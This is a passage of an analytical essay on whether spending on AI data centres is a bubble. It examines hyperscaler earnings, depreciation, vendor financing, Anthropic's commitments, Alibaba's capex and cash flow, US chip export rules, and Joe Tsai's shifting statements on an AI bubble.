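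After the October results, Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day, erasing $500 billion of market value, and Amazon's fell about 7% in late trading, while Microsoft's rose about 4%. All three had reported rapid cloud growth and enormous spending, so spending alone can't explain the difference. Microsoft beat analysts' forecasts and had spent less than they expected. Amazon and Alphabet fell short of analysts' forecasts, and Alphabet's search revenue grew 12% when analysts had expected 15%.

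According to Chittum, investors feared that AI was "cannibalizing" Google's search business. They were worried that AI was too popular, so the fall in Alphabet's shares is poor evidence that they doubted demand for it. The fear is still relevant to who will pay for data centers, because advertising has allowed Alphabet to build them without depending on lenders.

### The cost that arrives later

Profits look healthier than cash flow because a company spreads the cost of a server over the years it expects to use the machine, as depreciation, instead of deducting it all from profit at purchase.

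Alphabet's third-quarter capex of $51.4 billion shows how long the delay is. The company said about 65% of its investment in technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which it generally expects to use for six years. If that share applied to all the capex, it would come to about $33.4 billion, or roughly $5.6 billion of depreciation a year from one quarter's purchases. The true figure is slightly lower because a little of the capex went on other things. The buildings add less because Alphabet spreads their cost over as many as 40 years.

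Alphabet's total depreciation in the quarter was $8.4 billion, or about $33 billion a year. If it kept buying servers at the same rate for six years, it would be deducting about $134 billion a year for servers alone. That is about $100 billion more than its total depreciation now, an increase equal to about 60% of its current operating income. Google Cloud's annual revenue has grown by about $62 billion in the past year, so Alphabet could absorb the cost if growth continued for a few more years, but it would be in serious trouble if growth stopped while depreciation kept rising.

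The calculation also depends on how long the chips are worth running. If that were only three years, the same quarter's purchases would cost $11.1 billion a year. So far the evidence favors the longer life, since four-year-old H100s have been renting for more than they did a year ago. But this has happened during a shortage, when customers take whatever chips they can get.

### Can there be a bubble if the buildings are full?

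A full data center can be part of a bubble if its tenants pay with investors' money. Suppose investors give an AI company $10 billion and it spends the money on computing. The cloud provider reports higher revenue, orders more chips and borrows to build another data center. The chipmaker then uses some of its profit to guarantee the AI company's next lease. Everyone pays their bills and no building is empty, but the arrangement depends on investors putting in the next $10 billion. If they stopped, vacancy would be one of the last things to rise, and the chips might be out of date before anyone else needed them. Dalio had this kind of loss in mind when he distinguished the success of a technology from the success of the investments in it.

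Defenders of the spending reply that the money comes from customers who find AI useful, that revenue is growing too fast to be an accounting trick, and that the industry would sell even more if it could build faster. Both accounts are consistent with full data centers and rising revenue, so choosing between them requires knowing where the money ultimately comes from.

The claim that investors are paying for the computing was out of date by the autumn of 2026, at least for Anthropic. The company had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's revenue surged 1,127% year over year in Q3 2026* (2026), although it told investors that it was profitable on an adjusted basis. Its revenue was $16.8 billion, so customers covered about 97% of its operating costs. Some of those customers may be startups spending investors' money, but it is implausible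 that they account for most of that revenue.

Anthropic has $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). That averages more than $100 billion a year, well above its current revenue run rate of $81 billion. If the run rate kept rising by $10 billion a month, it would pass that level early in 2027. But *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) notes that the company warned in the same filing that growth may slow sharply. Ehsan adds that Amazon and Alphabet both have billions of dollars at stake in Anthropic. If it faltered, they would lose money both as shareholders and as suppliers.

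There is also good evidence that suppliers are financing their buyers. In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to guarantee the first 4.25 gigawatts of a data center for OpenAI in Ohio and to invest $1.5 billion in the developer, SoftBank's SB Energy. *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal* (Lilly, 2026) gives the full size as 8 gigawatts, while *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) gives 10. The guarantee suggests that the landlord was not confident OpenAI could pay for so much space.

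Alphabet's $567.7 billion of customer contracts includes $16.8 billion from Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google owns a minority stake. That is only 3% of the total, which suggests that sales to its own affiliates are not driving the growth. Alphabet's $98.5 billion of backstops and guarantees for other companies' data centers and power equipment is more worrying. The guarantees make a weak tenant's lease look safe to the landlord, but if the tenant doesn't pay, Alphabet must, probably at a time when it is losing cloud customers too.

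Debt is a smaller danger for the hyperscalers than for the companies around them. Over the past year, the four together paid for their capex out of what their businesses earned and had $62.4 billion left. Alphabet's operations brought in $127 billion in nine months, so it can easily carry $28.7 billion of new borrowing. But some of the hyperscalers' risk is outside their accounts. Meta is putting up only 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of data centers in Louisiana and Texas, which it will lease from 2028 and 2029. It has guaranteed the other investors' returns in Louisiana in case it doesn't renew the lease. Losing a single tenant could put a neocloud or a developer that has sold high-yield bonds out of business.

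Alphabet's sale of new shares and Anthropic's plan to list on the stock market in November also fit one of Lamont's four signs of a bubble, a surge in share issues. Two companies are too few to count as a surge, but Alphabet had no need to raise money this way in 2025.

The claim that supply limits sales has held up well. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in October that customers were "gobbling up" AI chips almost as fast as the company could install them. AWS's growth and the cost of renting chips both support his account. But the shortage doesn't show how much demand will remain when the capacity now on order arrives. Jassy expects AWS to grow more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. To do that, it would have to increase its revenue from a present run rate of $184 billion to about $360 billion a year by late 2028.

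## Alibaba's own spending and Tsai's change of view

In February 2025, a month before its chairman, Joe Tsai, warned of a bubble, Alibaba promised to invest at least 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) in cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. That was more than it had invested in them over the previous ten years, according to *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026). Fifteen months later, Alibaba's chief executive said the company would spend more than the 380 billion yuan.

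### How the plan grew

The chief executive, Eddie Wu (吴泳铭), dismissed fears of an AI bubble on 25 November 2025, saying one was unlikely in the next three years because AI resources would remain in short supply, TechNode reported. Yicai's *Alibaba’s Quarterly Profit Halves on Heavy AI Investment, Consumer Subsidies* adds that he now considered the 380 billion yuan a bit conservative. Wu's forecast is easier to check than Tsai's because it has an end date, November 2028. But a chip shortage doesn't rule out a bubble, because buyers want chips during one too.

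In May 2026 Wu told analysts that Alibaba would "overshoot" its original figure of 380 billion yuan and that not a "single card" in its servers was idle. Zhang, in *Alibaba Gains on Quarterly Profit Doubling as CEO Sees Clear AI Returns*, describes the figure as covering five years, while other accounts give three. The plan would average 76 billion yuan a year over five years, which would make overshooting it much less impressive.

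Alibaba then completed a sale of HK$80 billion (about $10 billion) of new shares in August and said all of the proceeds would go into AI, mainly infrastructure. Like Alphabet's share sale, this fits Lamont's sign of a surge in share issues. It is a poor fit for his sign of extreme overvaluation, because Alibaba's shares had fallen about 43% since the start of the year by the time of its November results, according to 凤凰网's *AI生意正火，阿里却被迫重新盘算未来* (2026).

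On 22 September, Wu set a target of more than 20 gigawatts of data centers by 2032, according to Yicai's *Alibaba CEO Says Machines Could Outthink Humans 1,000-Fold* (2026). The 钛媒体 commentary *吴泳铭首先要给20GW“找工作* ("Wu must first find the 20 gigawatts a job") cites forecasts by Goldman Sachs and others that put Alibaba's present capacity at 4–6 gigawatts. Alibaba would therefore have to expand its capacity to three to five times the current level. The commentary also cites a Bloomberg report that Microsoft plans 38 gigawatts by the same year.

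Alibaba would not pay for all of this itself. Wu said it would expand with partners, according to 澎湃新闻's *阿里CEO吴泳铭：计划训练5万亿至10万亿参数新模型* (2026), and the target covers data centers that Alibaba operates but may not own. In May he had also raised the possibility of building data centers jointly with service providers, who would buy servers made by Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head. Partners in such deals would bear some of the risk that capacity goes unused.

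### What Alibaba has spent

| Quarter ending | Capex | Free cash flow | Growth in cloud revenue over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | about 27bn yuan ($3.9bn) | –17.3bn yuan | 38% |
| June 2026 | 67.7bn yuan | –44.7bn yuan | 45% |
| September 2026 | 50.5bn yuan | –34.5bn yuan | 53% |

The June figures come from Alibaba's *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) and the September figures from 饶. The March capex figure is converted from the dollar amount in The Stack's *Alibaba's profit takes a hit as data centre bill spikes*. Alibaba spent 118.2 billion yuan in the two latest quarters, or 31% of the originally planned amount in a sixth of the planned time.

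These figures cover the whole group, however, and the plan covers only AI and cloud infrastructure. Toby Xu, the finance chief, said in Alibaba's results for September 2025 that about 120 billion yuan of capex had gone into AI and cloud over the previous four quarters, or 30 billion a quarter. Group capex averaged 35 billion in the last two of those quarters, which suggests roughly 85% of it counted toward the plan. If the same share held in 2026, the latest two quarters used about 27% of the plan. The share has probably risen, because Alibaba attributes the recent increase in capex almost entirely to computing.

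Alibaba's group capex since April 2025 comes to about 215 billion yuan, excluding the December 2025 quarter. That is 57% of the planned 380 billion, halfway through a three-year schedule. At the pace of the latest two quarters, Alibaba would pass 380 billion by the middle of 2027, well ahead of that schedule and nearly three years ahead of a five-year one.

Some of the extra spending went to higher prices for chip components and added no capacity. Alibaba gave these prices as one reason for the increase in both quarters, along with the timing of its purchases and the processors it needs for AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks for users. 东方财富网's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026) lists the faster expansion of computing capacity first among the reasons for the September quarter.

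### Whether the money is coming back

Demand for Alibaba's cloud has grown faster as the company has spent more. In the September quarter, cloud revenue rose 53% to 61 billion yuan, and revenue from outside customers rose 64%, according to Telecompaper's *Alibaba revenue jumps 10% in September quarter on AI cloud growth*. Revenue from outside customers is the better measure of demand from others, because Alibaba's own apps also use its cloud. Sales of AI products more than doubled for the thirteenth quarter in a row.

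In August, Wu said Alibaba would recover its spending on AI computing within three years. He thought that might fall to two and a half years or even two as its profit margins improved, according to 界面's *阿里吴泳铭：AI算力Capex投资回报确定性非常高* (2026). Three months earlier, he had spoken only of clear returns over three to five years.

The three-year claim can be roughly checked in the same way as the return at AWS. Over the year to September 2026, Alibaba's quarterly cloud revenue grew by about 21 billion yuan, and the cloud unit's quarterly operating profit grew by about 4.8 billion by the company's own adjusted measure. Annualized, these increases come to about 84 billion yuan of revenue and 19 billion of profit. Alibaba had put about 120 billion yuan into AI and cloud in the preceding four quarters, so each yuan invested was followed by about 0.70 yuan of extra annual revenue and 0.16 yuan of extra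 annual profit. AWS had less extra revenue per dollar invested but considerably more extra operating income.

At a profit of 0.16 yuan a year for each yuan spent, Alibaba would need about six years to get its money back. But that profit is after depreciation, and payback periods are normally calculated from cash flow. If the equipment lasts six years, adding back a sixth of its cost each year raises the return to about 0.33 yuan and shortens the payback period to three years. Wu's claim is therefore plausible for the money spent up to September 2025, although some of the growth came from later purchases. It is less certain for what Alibaba bought in 2026 at higher prices.

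The calculation also leaves out the unit that develops Alibaba's models and the Qwen app. That unit lost 10.5 billion yuan in the September quarter on 4.4 billion of revenue, partly because answering users' requests takes so much computing. The cloud unit made a profit of 8.8 billion, so the two together still lost money, though much less than in the June quarter.

Alibaba's cash is more stretched than that of the four big American companies, which together could still cover their capex from operations. In the June and September quarters, Alibaba's operations brought in 38.6 billion yuan, about a third of what it spent. The September figure would have been lower if some cloud customers had not paid in advance, according to 东方财富网's *阿里最新财报：云外部收入增长64%* (2026). Those payments are a small sign of the customer commitment that Tsai found missing elsewhere.

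Alibaba can afford the outflow for now. At the end of September it had 488 billion yuan of cash and other liquid investments, before subtracting its debts, which would cover about three years of outflow at the recent rate. Those liquid funds rose by only 13 billion yuan over the quarter, even though the share sale raised nearly 70 billion. Wu expects investment to be heaviest in 2027 and the first half of 2028, and cash flow to turn positive in the second half of 2028.

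### The new chip export rules

On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department announced new export rules for advanced AI chips. Any data center in the world that might supply computing to companies from China or other restricted countries will need a license to obtain such chips and servers. Data centers that already serve these customers have 90 days to get one. The rules target Chinese companies that use advanced chips remotely through data centers abroad, as 凤凰网 explains.

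Three days later Wu told analysts that Alibaba might lower its 20-gigawatt target and reduce its capex somewhat, according to 钛媒体's *吴泳铭：建设超过20GW规模全球数据中心的目标可能下调*. He expected cloud revenue to grow by 30–45% next year, down from 53% in the latest quarter, and by more than 50% in 2028, by which time he expected T-Head to be making its new chips in large numbers. He kept a target of more than $100 billion of cloud revenue from outside customers by 2030. Alibaba's total cloud revenue is now running at about $36 billion a year, so it would have to grow by at least 29% a year to reach that target.

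If Alibaba cuts its plans, that will be poor evidence that it had planned too much. Wu said at the same time that AI computing was still scarce worldwide, especially in China, according to 东方财富网's *阿里CEO吴泳铭：AI算力全球依然供不应求* (2026). The brokerage Mizuho called the effect a delay that left its case for the shares unchanged, and thought scarcity might support cloud prices. The rules could still produce the kind of empty buildings Tsai worried about, because a data center in Southeast Asia built for Chinese tenants may now be unable to get chips for them, however much computing those tenants want.

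### What Tsai has said since

On 4 February 2026, Tsai told the World Governments Summit in Dubai that "there is no bubble". Khan (2026), in *There is no AI bubble, Alibaba Group chairman says*, reports his reasons. Tsai said that the big companies had gone from spending $60–80 billion each to $120–150 billion in a year. He called this "astounding", much as he had in Hong Kong, but this time he thought the money was needed. He said people still believed in the "scaling law", the observation that AI models improve predictably as developers give them more computing power. Models were also using more computing power to reason before they answered, and generating images and video also took a lot.

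Tsai did not expect these trends to reverse, and "in that sense" he saw no bubble. The headline leaves out that qualification. He added that he would hate to be the chief financial officer of one of these companies, because they had to explain the return on investment to investors and "they can't do that".

These two statements are compatible if a bubble means only that demand for computing will disappoint, but they are much harder to reconcile if it also means that returns will disappoint. A company can run every chip it owns and still lose money, and Tsai's comment about finance chiefs did not rule that out. Neither did his argument from the scaling law, which explains why developers want more computing but not who will pay them enough to cover the cost.

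He came closer to addressing that question in a talk at Stanford's business school, which Stanford GSB (2026) released as a podcast on 20 March. He said infrastructure takes a long time to secure, so "you just have to believe that there's going to be demand", but that this belief should rest on what users and businesses need. He thought "a lot of philosophical pursuit of AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that could do most of what people can) was driving demand at the time. He said companies ultimately had to look at "what the market can bear".

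This is more cautious than his remarks in Dubai. If some of the demand for computing comes from developers pursuing AGI, busy chips may show only that investors are willing to fund the pursuit. Yet Tsai was quite lenient about Alibaba's own AI spending. When people asked about the return on it, he said the investment was strategically important and "you're not going to focus today on ROI".

By June he was more enthusiastic. At the VivaTech conference in Paris, he put the potential market for AI at $50 trillion, five times his estimate in Hong Kong, and said "that's why we're all in on AI", according to Ye (2026), in *‘We’re all in’*. The larger number comes from a looser calculation. In 2025 he had assumed that AI would do a fifth of human work at a 20% discount. In Paris he counted all the output he attributed to human productivity and intelligence, about half of the world total. Applying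 his earlier assumptions to that output would give a market of $8 trillion, slightly less than his Hong Kong estimate.

He also said in Paris that companies that only make models were "very hot" and seemed to be capturing much of the value, but might not keep it. If they don't, OpenAI and Anthropic will find it harder to pay for the computing they have committed to buy. Tsai himself concluded that Alibaba should invest in chips, cloud, models and apps all at once.

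### What he took back

Tsai withdrew his claim that a bubble was beginning, at least with regard to demand for computing. He also in effect dropped his doubts about the size of the spending. In March 2025 he thought that several hundred billion dollars was not "entirely necessary", but by February 2026 he was defending budgets about twice as large.

Tsai never withdrew his claim that companies were investing ahead of demand. In Dubai he repeated it almost word for word, saying that people were "anticipating future demand", but this time he gave it as a reason not to worry. In Dubai, at Stanford and in the reported remarks from Paris, he did not return to his complaint about funds that build on spec without customers.

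He had good grounds to change his mind. Rents for AI chips had been recovering since October 2025, so the market was tightening when he spoke in Dubai. However, the reasons he gave were about how developers build and run models, and mostly concerned trends that had begun before his Hong Kong speech. In January 2025, for example, DeepSeek's R1 was already using extra computing to reason through its answers.

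### Was he inconsistent?

Alibaba planned to spend about $17 billion a year, roughly a sixth of what Amazon alone had pledged for 2025. That gap is one reply to the charge that Tsai criticized Americans for building ahead of demand while his own company was doing the same.

That reply is weaker when spending is compared with the size of each company's existing cloud business, because by that measure Alibaba has been building about as aggressively as Amazon. Alibaba's plan averages 127 billion yuan a year, about 80% of its cloud business's annualized revenue in late 2025. AWS's capex that year was about three-quarters of its revenue. In the two latest quarters Alibaba's capex was 108% of its cloud revenue, and AWS's was 111% in the September quarter.

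Another reply is that Alibaba has its own cloud customers. Their growing use of its services is good evidence that Alibaba did not overbuild. But Amazon, Microsoft and Google also had cloud customers, and Tsai made no exception for them when he questioned US spending, so anyone who excuses Alibaba on these grounds has to excuse them too.

Tsai has a much better defense of his sharpest complaint, which was about funds that raise money for data centers with no tenant in sight. Such a fund has no other use for the building if nobody comes, while a cloud company like Alibaba is expanding to serve a growing business and can run its own shopping and AI services on spare machines. Tsai could consistently warn investors about these funds and approve Alibaba's plan in the same month. He was therefore inconsistent only in his broader claims that the American sums were excessive and that companies were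 building ahead of demand.

Tsai's warning and his retraction both suited Alibaba. In March 2025 it had small, open models to promote. By February 2026 it was on course to spend more than it had planned, and selling HK$80 billion of shares six months later would have been hard if its chairman still saw a bubble. Wu promised a three-year payback in the same month as that sale. T-Head has since filed confidentially for a stock-market listing, which gives Alibaba another reason to want investors confident about AI chips.

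This doesn't make either statement false, but it is a reason to give more weight to what Tsai said against his company's interest. After he had stopped seeing a bubble, he said that finance chiefs could not explain their returns and worried that the pursuit of AGI was inflating demand. Both remarks applied to Alibaba as much as to any other company.
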